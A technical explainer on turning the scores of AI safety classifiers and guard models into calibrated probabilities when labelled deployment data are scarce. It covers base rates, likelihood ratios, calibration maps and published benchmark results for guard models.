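# Turning safety classifier scores into probabilities without labelled calibration data

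## Scores, likelihood ratios and base rates

A safety classifier is a model that takes text, or a record of what an AI system has done, and returns a score that is higher the more the item looks like misuse or harmful content. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's replies. When the score passes a threshold, the system may block the reply, send the exchange to a check that uses more compute, or alert a reviewer.

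Many safety classifiers give scores from 0 to 1, which look like probabilities, but a score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten items with that score are harmful. Engineers normally convert scores to probabilities with a calibration map, a function they fit on items from their own traffic whose true labels they know. Often they have no such items, only a stream of unlabelled scores, a rough idea of how common harm is, and perhaps a published accuracy figure for the classifier. Versions of this problem arose in speaker recognition, forensic science, credit scoring and medical statistics before they arose in AI safety, and much of the theory comes from those fields.

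### Where a score comes from

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model. It receives the text along with a policy and writes a verdict, usually a single word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To choose the next token (a word or a piece of one), a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to get a score from these logits, which is to keep only those of the two verdict tokens and renormalise over the pair.

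$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *PSRT* (2025), a paper on faster guard models, gives the same identity for the "safe" token. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so logits of 5 and 2 give the same score, 0.95, as logits of 1 and −2. This score is the probability that the model's next token is "unsafe", given that it is one of the two words, and the formula does not ensure that it matches how often such texts are harmful.

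A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the deployed model's internal activations as the model runs, without producing a verdict first, so it adds little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version for Anthropic's models, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and puts the resulting logit through the sigmoid. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token. In the paper's main comparison, the score for a chunk of conversation is the highest score of any token in it. Training gave equal weight to harmful and benign chunks, so even a perfect fit would give probabilities that assume half of all chunks are harmful.

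An operator can also ask a language model for a rating from 0 to 100. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, point out that some commercial interfaces return no token probabilities, which leaves few other options. Such ratings are coarse. When they asked one model for its confidence on a sentiment task, it used eight distinct values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models answering quiz and mathematics questions used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. One of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Neither paper tested ratings of harm, but if those cluster in the same way, an operator would have only a few thresholds to choose from.

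A rating may also measure something other than probability. The guard model FlexGuard (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) rates severity from 0 to 100, so a clear but mild violation should score low.

### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the items to which it gives probability $p$ are harmful. Of 1,000 prompts scored 0.2, about 200 should be harmful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical machine learning, writes the condition as $P(Y=1 \mid s(x)) = s(x)$, where $Y=1$ marks a positive case and $s(x)$ is the score of item $x$.

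The safety literature uses "calibrated" more loosely. Alfano and colleagues call their probe calibrated once they have set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, and Ding and colleagues call a score calibrated when it tracks severity. Liu and colleagues' definition comes closer, but it concerns the predicted class. When a guard model answers "safe" with confidence 0.9, it should be right nine times in ten. They measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Guard models do show such gaps. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for instance, reports an ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard.

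Discrimination is distinct from calibration and measures how well the scores separate harmful items from benign ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. One classifier gives every harmful prompt 0.52 and every benign prompt 0.51. It ranks every harmful prompt above every benign one, so a threshold between the two scores makes no mistakes, but the scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since the right values are 1 and 0. Another classifier gives all 1,000 prompts a score of 0.01. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use its scores to choose which prompt to open. Flores and colleagues call this a climatological forecast, the weather forecaster's term for assigning every case the long-run average.

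A calibration map can fix the classifier that outputs 0.51 and 0.52 by changing those values to 0 and 1, but no map can make the constant classifier separate the classes, because it gives every input the same score.

### From likelihood ratio to probability

What a score contributes as evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that score is among harmful items than among benign ones. Write $H$ for harmful, $B$ for benign, $s$ for the score and $\pi$ for the base rate, the share of items in the stream that are truly harmful. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class after seeing the score:

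$$P(H \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid H)\,\pi}{P(s)}, \qquad P(B \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid B)\,(1-\pi)}{P(s)}$$

Dividing the left equation by the right one cancels $P(s)$, the overall frequency of the score:

$$\frac{P(H \mid s)}{P(B \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid H)}{P(s \mid B)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Posterior odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$ that the item is harmful. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log posterior odds equal the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) plus the log prior odds.

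Suppose a score has a likelihood ratio of 99. If half of all items are harmful, the prior odds are 1, the posterior odds are 99, and the probability of harm is 99%. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the posterior odds are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, and the probability is just under 1%. Counting items gives the same result. Ten million items at that base rate include 1,000 harmful ones and 9,999,000 benign ones. If 9.9% of the harmful items and 0.1% of the benign ones get this score, that makes 99 harmful items and 9,999 benign ones.

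Base rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. At a base rate of 0.05%, the same likelihood ratio of 99 gives a probability of 4.7%. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates substantially. When the posterior probability is small, a base rate that is five times too high makes the posterior nearly five times too high.

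The odds formula also works for a flag without a score. Its likelihood ratio is the share of harmful items flagged divided by the share of benign items flagged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99.9% of benign interactions pass, which gives its flags a likelihood ratio of 900 (90% / 0.1%). At a base rate of 0.1%, 47.4% of the interactions it flags are attacks. That share, the precision, is an average over everything above the threshold, and an item just above the threshold is usually less likely to be harmful than one far above it.

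The same arithmetic moves a calibrated probability from one base rate to another. If a classifier is calibrated on data with base rate $\pi_0$ and outputs $p$, then for a stream with base rate $\pi$

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

An output of 0.99 from a probe calibrated on a half-and-half mixture thus becomes about 0.01 at a base rate of one in 10,000. The correction assumes what Flores and colleagues call label shift, in which the class proportions change but the distribution of items within each class stays the same. It also requires $p$ to be calibrated at $\pi_0$, because it does not remove existing distortion in the score.

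### The ROC curve and its summaries

Published evaluations rarely give likelihood ratios. They give error rates, or summaries of them. Take six items with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, of which those at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 are harmful. Lowering the threshold one item at a time gives:

| Flag items scoring at least | True-positive rate (harmful items flagged) | False-positive rate (benign items flagged) |
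|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is an operating point, and the ROC curve plots these points with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. The area under the curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one. Here the harmful item scores higher in eight of the nine harmful-benign pairs (the exception is the harmful item at 0.5 against the benign one at 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of harmful items missed equals the share of benign items flagged. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier misses one of the three harmful items and flags one of the three benign items, so the equal error rate is 1/3.

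Dividing all six scores by ten would change the thresholds but not either rate column, so the AUC does not measure calibration. The AUC also does not depend on the base rate, because each rate is calculated within a single class. In the worked cases of *Evaluating Deception*, precision varies more than tenfold as the base rate changes, while the detector's AUC stays the same.

### From a probability to a decision

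A calibrated probability turns into a decision once someone puts a price on the two kinds of error. Let a false alarm cost $C_{FA}$ and a missed harmful item cost $C_{miss}$, with correct decisions costing nothing. Flagging an item with probability $p$ of harm costs $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ on average, and letting it pass costs $p\,C_{miss}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

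If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging an item is 1%. The item with a likelihood ratio of 99 at a base rate of one in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.98%, just below that threshold.

Developers often choose a threshold without estimating probabilities. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the one that minimised a weighted error on labelled validation data, where the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate on attacks. The weights apply to rates, and benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a single miss can still count for far more than a single false alarm. With one attack in 10,000 prompts, a miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. Because the weights combine how bad each error is with the base rate, an operator who later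 learns that attacks have become more common has to separate the two before resetting the threshold.

Flores and colleagues observe that, for one fixed decision, the true probability only needs to be on the same side of the cost threshold as the score. Calibration over a wider range matters when costs differ between uses or the base rate is uncertain.

### Why labelled deployment data are scarce

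All of this would be routine with a few thousand labelled items from the deployment stream, but the most obvious obstacle is that harmful items are rare. At one harmful item in 10,000, reviewers would have to label a million random items to find about 100 harmful ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic used a model to search the human side of some 133 million exchanges with contractors for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not customers, but even a search of this size produced almost no examples for fitting the harmful side of a calibration map.

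Reading only the high-scoring items takes less work but misses the harmful items that the classifier scored low. Operating logs do not show how many such items there are either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production defence for AI agents, notes that the defence's allow and block rates are not estimates of its error rates, because those require known labels or independent adjudication.

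Its routine metrics also leave out the raw prompts, and privacy limits reviewers elsewhere too. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* describes a system Anthropic built to find broad patterns of use without having people read millions of conversations. Developers therefore get their labelled data from other sources. Kramár and colleagues took some of their benign examples from Google traffic with personal data removed, and their attacks were synthetic or came from security experts. Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data and set thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Synthetic attacks may score quite differently from real users' attacks.

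Even when people can read the text, they disagree about the label. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark with strict, moderate and loose policies, so the same item can be harmful under one policy and benign under another. A language model's proposed labels matched the human labels on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Alfano and colleagues leave a chunk unlabelled when their automated judge gives conflicting verdicts. That keeps the training labels cleaner, but it removes the borderline cases, where a calibrated probability would be most useful.

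Labels also go out of date. Cunningham and colleagues note that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how malicious use of Claude models has changed since the company's 2025 reports. An attacker who learns to phrase requests so that they score low changes the distribution of scores among harmful items. This changes the likelihood ratio of every score, which correcting for a new base rate does not fix.

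## How well guard models' scores serve as probabilities

An operator with labelled items from the deployment stream can fit a calibration map in a few lines of code. Three such maps are in common use, and they are the standard for judging methods that don't use labels.

### Maps fitted on labelled items

A guard model's raw score is $\sigma(z)$, where $z = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$ is its logit difference and $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid. The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one.

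Platt scaling stretches and shifts $z$ before applying the sigmoid:

$$q = \sigma(az + b)$$

Platt (1999) devised Platt scaling for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose outputs are not probabilities. It sets the log odds of $q$ to $az+b$, and the operator picks the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels, $-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i) \,\right]$, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Platt scaling therefore assumes that the log posterior odds are a straight-line function of $z$. Subtracting the log prior odds of the calibration set changes only the constant, so the LLR must also be a straight-line function of $z$.

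Temperature scaling has one parameter, $T$:

$$q = \sigma(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. At $z=4$ the raw score is 0.98, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.88. But $z=0$ gives 0.5 at any temperature, so the method assumes that a raw score of 0.5 is already correct. If a guard's scores are biased towards "safe" on every input, correcting them requires the shift $b$, which temperature scaling lacks.

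Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. Among all non-decreasing functions $f$ of the score $s$, it finds the one that minimises $\sum_i (f(s_i)-y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The solution is a step function, and the data determine how many steps it has. The six items from the earlier example have scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The harmful item at 0.5 and the benign one at 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both their average label, 0.5. The fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Any new item that scores above 0.8 would get a probability of 1 based on two examples, which is why isotonic regression needs more labels than the other two maps.

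Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression and several other methods on image and text classifiers. For one image classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. On a two-way sentiment task, which is closer to what a guard model does, the two methods did about equally well, cutting the ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% and 1.7% respectively. The uncorrected networks were mostly overconfident. The paper's explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, so further training keeps increasing confidence. All the methods need a held-out labelled set, which Guo and colleagues assume comes from the same distribution as the data the classifier will be used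 on.

### Nine guard models on 12 benchmarks

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on seven sets of prompts, four sets of responses and one set built from jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The guards are the first three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, two classifiers from the HarmBench project, and MD-Judge. They date from December 2023 to July 2024, so all of them are now more than two years old.

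Six of the nine guards can classify prompts, and their average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. All nine can classify responses, where the averages ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for HarmBench's Llama-based classifier. A single guard's ECE could also vary widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, and the first Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%, so no fixed correction could suit a guard on all of these sets.

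Much of the calibration error comes from overconfidence. On the prompts in the WildGuardMix benchmark, WildGuard and the first and third versions of Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of the benign ones, so about 28% of its verdicts were wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 28.6%, close to the 28% it would have had if it had given every verdict with 100% confidence. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would not catch most of the harmful prompts it missed.

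On the jailbreak set, ECE for prompts ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. WildGuard had the lowest ECE and an F1 of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items flagged). Liu and colleagues think this suggests that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable confidence. But WildGuard's two figures are hard to explain by overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means at most about 13% of prompts were misclassified, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 35 points would have to come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, which would be strange for a guard that usually gives high confidence. Either WildGuard behaves very differently on jailbreak prompts or one of the figures is wrong.

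Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. The first Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. These subsets have only 33 to 69 answers each, spread over up to 15 bins, so some of the difference is probably noise. Still, the old calibration map may not hold after an operator changes the chat model that a guard checks.

### Two corrections that need no labels

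Liu and colleagues also tested two corrections that use no labels. Other researchers had designed them to make language models more accurate as classifiers.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced contextual calibration for GPT-3, which they turned into a classifier by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. They found that the model favoured some answers whatever the input was. After one negative and one positive film review, for instance, it rated the string "N/A" 61.8% positive. To remove this bias, the user gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and records the probability of each answer. On real inputs, the user divides each answer's probability by the recorded one and rescales the results to sum to one. For a guard whose logit difference on the content-free input is $z_0$, this amounts to

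$$q = \sigma(z - z_0)$$

and the content-free input itself now scores exactly 0.5. Zhao and colleagues reported gains in accuracy of up to 30 percentage points. They note that their goal is distinct from statistical calibration, the matching of confidence to accuracy.

Batch calibration reads the bias from real inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average the model's probability for each answer over a batch of unlabelled items and divide by that average. If $m$ is the guard's mean probability of "unsafe" over the batch, the corrected score is

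$$q = \sigma\!\left(z - \log\frac{m}{1-m}\right)$$

About ten unlabelled examples were enough for good results. On 13 language tasks, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller of two PaLM 2 models. The paper also shows that a content-free input can mislead. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question, using "N/A" for both the sentence and the question made the model more likely to answer "yes", apparently because the two strings matched.

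In their comparison on guard models, Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied that temperature to every other benchmark. They used a single space as the content-free input and a whole test set as each batch. The table gives average ECE in per cent.

| Guard | Prompts: raw | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Responses: raw | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
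|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
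| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best on prompts and temperature scaling on responses. The prompt result depends heavily on two benchmarks that contain no benign items. On such a set, a guard that calls everything harmful with full confidence has an ECE of zero, so any increase in the probability of "unsafe" looks like better calibration. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 199 on every prompt. This cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two all-harmful sets but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation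 set, where most prompts are benign. On the five sets that contain both harmful and benign prompts, contextual calibration lowers the average ECE of only two of the six guards, the first Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive.

On responses, it raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards. A blank response still has context because the guard also reads the prompt. With a blank response, the first Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62.1% after safe prompts and 29.0% after unsafe ones, so there is no single bias that a blank response can measure.

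Batch calibration does not account for the base rate of harm. With a threshold of 0.5, the corrected guard flags every item that scores above the batch average, however rare harm is. This does little damage when about half the batch is harmful. On WildGuardMix prompts, 44% of which are harmful, batch calibration lowered the ECE of five guards out of six. On ToxicChat, where 13% are harmful, it raised the ECE of all six, and Aegis Permissive went from 8.2% to 27.9%. Liu and colleagues also suspect that class proportions are the cause. Most deployment streams have a far smaller share of harmful items than ToxicChat.

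The temperatures in the table were at a disadvantage because they came from a different benchmark, XSTest. Liu and colleagues also tested temperatures fitted on 100 labelled items from WildGuardMix's training set. On WildGuardMix prompts, these reduced the three Llama Guards' ECE from 28.6%, 26.8% and 20.5% to 19.9%, 19.9% and 16.4%, a bigger improvement than the XSTest temperatures gave. Contextual calibration, which needs no labels, still did better for the second and third versions, at 15.3% and 15.0%. These guards miss many harmful prompts and rarely flag benign ones, and a temperature cannot correct this bias toward classifying prompts as safe. Platt scaling can correct both the bias and the overconfidence, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

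### Why a shift does not give a likelihood ratio

In the notation of Platt scaling, contextual and batch calibration both set $a$ to 1 and change only $b$. They move the point where the guard switches from "safe" to "unsafe" but do not change how fast the odds rise with the score, so a guard that is overconfident at both ends of the score range remains overconfident.

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires separate scores for harmful and benign items. A blank input belongs to neither group, and a batch average mixes the two in unknown proportions, so very different streams can have the same average. If 10% of a stream is harmful and a perfect guard gives those items 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.1. If nothing in the stream is harmful and a useless guard gives every item 0.1, the average is also 0.1. Batch calibration makes the same shift in both cases, although 0.1 is the true base rate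 in the first stream and entirely error in the second.

The one exception is a guard that is already calibrated on the stream. Its average score equals the base rate, and dividing its posterior odds by the prior odds gives exactly the likelihood ratio. But an operator can't tell from unlabelled scores alone whether the guard is calibrated, and if it is, its original scores are already the probabilities the operator wants.

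### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures how far the slope is off for general-purpose language models used as moderators. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets, and roughly half of the items are harmful. Hu gave six open models, released between 2023 and early 2025, a choice between an option that flags the item and one that doesn't, and took the score from the probabilities of the two option letters. For each model, Hu fitted one temperature on half of the pooled items (about 700 labels), measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits.

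| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures were large, ranging from 2.7 to 9.0. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.62 at 9.0. These temperatures correspond to Platt scaling slopes between 0.11 and 0.37, whereas contextual and batch calibration would leave the slope at 1.

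Llama-3.1-8B had the largest error left after scaling. It flagged 85% of benign items and was right on 54% of items overall. The fitted temperature mostly moves its scores towards 0.5, which brings its confidence closer to its poor accuracy without improving its moderation. The order of the options also mattered. When Hu swapped the two letters, the model's false-alarm rate on one dataset dropped from 97% to 33%. A calibration map is therefore specific to a model and its prompt, and a change to either calls for a new fit.

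Hu also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. These stated values had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for all six models, but they were less useful for identifying wrong answers.

Hu ran the same test on four dedicated guard models without temperature scaling. Hu left out one dataset, on everyday moral judgements, because it falls outside what the guards are built to detect.

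| Guard | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

All four guards were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model. The figures for Aegis and WildGuard are somewhat too favourable, because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test datasets. Where there was no known overlap, the guards' ECE averaged 13%. ShieldGemma missed half the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm, and recalibrating its scores would not extend that coverage.

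### Newer guards and hosted services

Newer guards are better calibrated on familiar inputs. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE between 2% and 9% for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on eight standard tests of prompts and responses. The same model's ECE was between 39% and 49% on records of AI agents at work and on tasks where the guard must apply a policy supplied with the input. Every public guard tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of these unfamiliar kinds of input.

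They then tried to calibrate a guard of their own for the same inputs. Without calibration, its ECE averaged about 30%. A temperature fitted on labelled synthetic data, which contained different kinds of input, reduced that to 18.5%. Contextual calibration, which uses no labels, reduced it to 15.3%. Their own training method reached 7.9%, but it needs labelled examples, each rewritten in several formats.

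*Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE of the guards tested, at 8.75%. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which are especially dangerous when a guard acts without review. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but gave substantially more of these than LLaDA-Guard.

Detecting harm without labels does not by itself produce probabilities. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns without labelled examples, but its scores are on a different scale in each cluster of inputs. The method makes the scores comparable by fitting a separate straight-line map for each cluster on a small labelled sample. A single map for all inputs could be accurate on average but still be wrong within each cluster.

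Two other papers calibrate language models without labels, but on different tasks. *BaseCal* (2026) does this for question answering, using signals from the base model, and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) adapts a reasoning model's confidence on the target task itself. Both estimate the probability that the model's own answer is correct, and neither shows that the same approach would work for estimating the probability that someone else's text is harmful.

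Hosted services may not return usable probabilities. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation interfaces out of their study because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". Pham and colleagues could not compute an ECE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 because the interfaces returned no token probabilities, and Hu had the same problem with GPT-5.4 mini. Temperature scaling and the two label-free corrections need token probabilities. An operator who has only a final score or a stated confidence can still fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to it, but this requires labels.

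### From a balanced benchmark to rare harm

Correcting for the base rate is enough to adapt a score-to-probability map from a half-harmful benchmark to real traffic only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, and it may well not. XSTest's 250 safe prompts were written to resemble unsafe ones, while most ordinary requests look nothing like them. Benign traffic would then get high scores less often than the benchmark's benign prompts do, so a high score would be stronger evidence of harm than the benchmark implies. Harmful requests from real users may also differ from the benchmark's, which could raise or lower the likelihood ratio.

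The ECE also changes with the base rate. Hu reports it separately for harmful and benign items. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, which gave about 37% on the balanced set. If 1% of items were harmful and the scores within each class stayed the same, it would be about 72%. For OLMo-2-7B it was 31% on harmful items and 6.3% on benign ones, so the same change would lower its ECE from about 13% to about 6%, even though it misses 54% of harmful items. At one harmful item in 10,000, a guard that gave every item a probability of zero would have an ECE of 0.01%, so a low ECE at that base rate is almost no evidence that the scores are accurate for harmful items.

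A balanced benchmark also has too few benign items to calibrate the top of the scale. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a score must have a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 before harm is as likely as not, so no more than about one benign item in 10,000 can score in that range. Even if none of Safety-Flag's roughly 700 benign items scored above a threshold, the true false-alarm rate there could still be as high as 0.4%. A reviewer of flagged items would then see at least 40 benign items for every harmful one.

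## The equal-variance Gaussian model

Where there are no labelled items at the top of the score scale, a calibration map has to depend on an assumption about the shape of the score distributions. The simplest common assumption is that harmful and benign scores each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is then a straight-line function of the score, and three numbers determine the line: the mean scores of harmful and benign items and the shared variance. Platt scaling also fits a straight line, but it needs a label for every item it learns from, whereas the Gaussian model needs only these three numbers, which could in principle come from somewhere other than a labelled set.

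Most of the theory comes from speaker recognition, where a system scores how likely it is that two recordings come from the same person. Pairs from the same speaker correspond to harmful items, and pairs from different speakers to benign ones.

### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

Suppose a system replaces every score with a likelihood ratio $r$. Since $r$ is also a score, it has its own likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which harmful items receive the value $r$ divided by the rate at which benign items do. In a calibrated system this ratio must equal $r$, so a value of 20 should be 20 times as common among harmful items as among benign ones. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, define calibration by this property, which they state as "the LR of the LR is the LR".

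The condition holds because raw scores with the same likelihood ratio can be grouped without changing that ratio. For example, each raw score with a likelihood ratio of 20 is 20 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones, so the group of all such scores is too. A system that computes $r$ from a statistical model of its scores always meets the condition if real items follow that model. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer therefore call a system well calibrated only if the condition also holds approximately on an independent set of labelled items.

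The condition carries over to logarithms. Write $x$ for the LLR, and $f_H$ and $f_B$ for the densities of $x$ among harmful and benign items. Then

$$x = \ln\frac{f_H(x)}{f_B(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f_H(x) = e^{x} f_B(x)$$

Anyone who knows how a calibrated LLR is distributed among benign items can therefore work out its distribution among harmful items, and the reverse. The condition also restricts the benign distribution itself. Because $f_H$ is a density, it integrates to 1, so $e^x f_B(x)$ must integrate to 1 as well. That integral is the average likelihood ratio over benign items. A classifier with only three possible scores shows the same thing in whole numbers:

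| Score | Share of benign items | Share of harmful items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 1/9 |
| Medium | 9% | 30% | 10/3 |
| High | 1% | 60% | 60 |

The average likelihood ratio $r$ over benign items is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.09 × 10/3 + 0.01 × 60 = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1. In each product the benign share cancels and leaves the harmful share, and the harmful shares sum to 1 for any classifier. At most one benign item in 10,000 can therefore have a likelihood ratio of 10,000 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. Among harmful items, the average of $1/r$ is 1.

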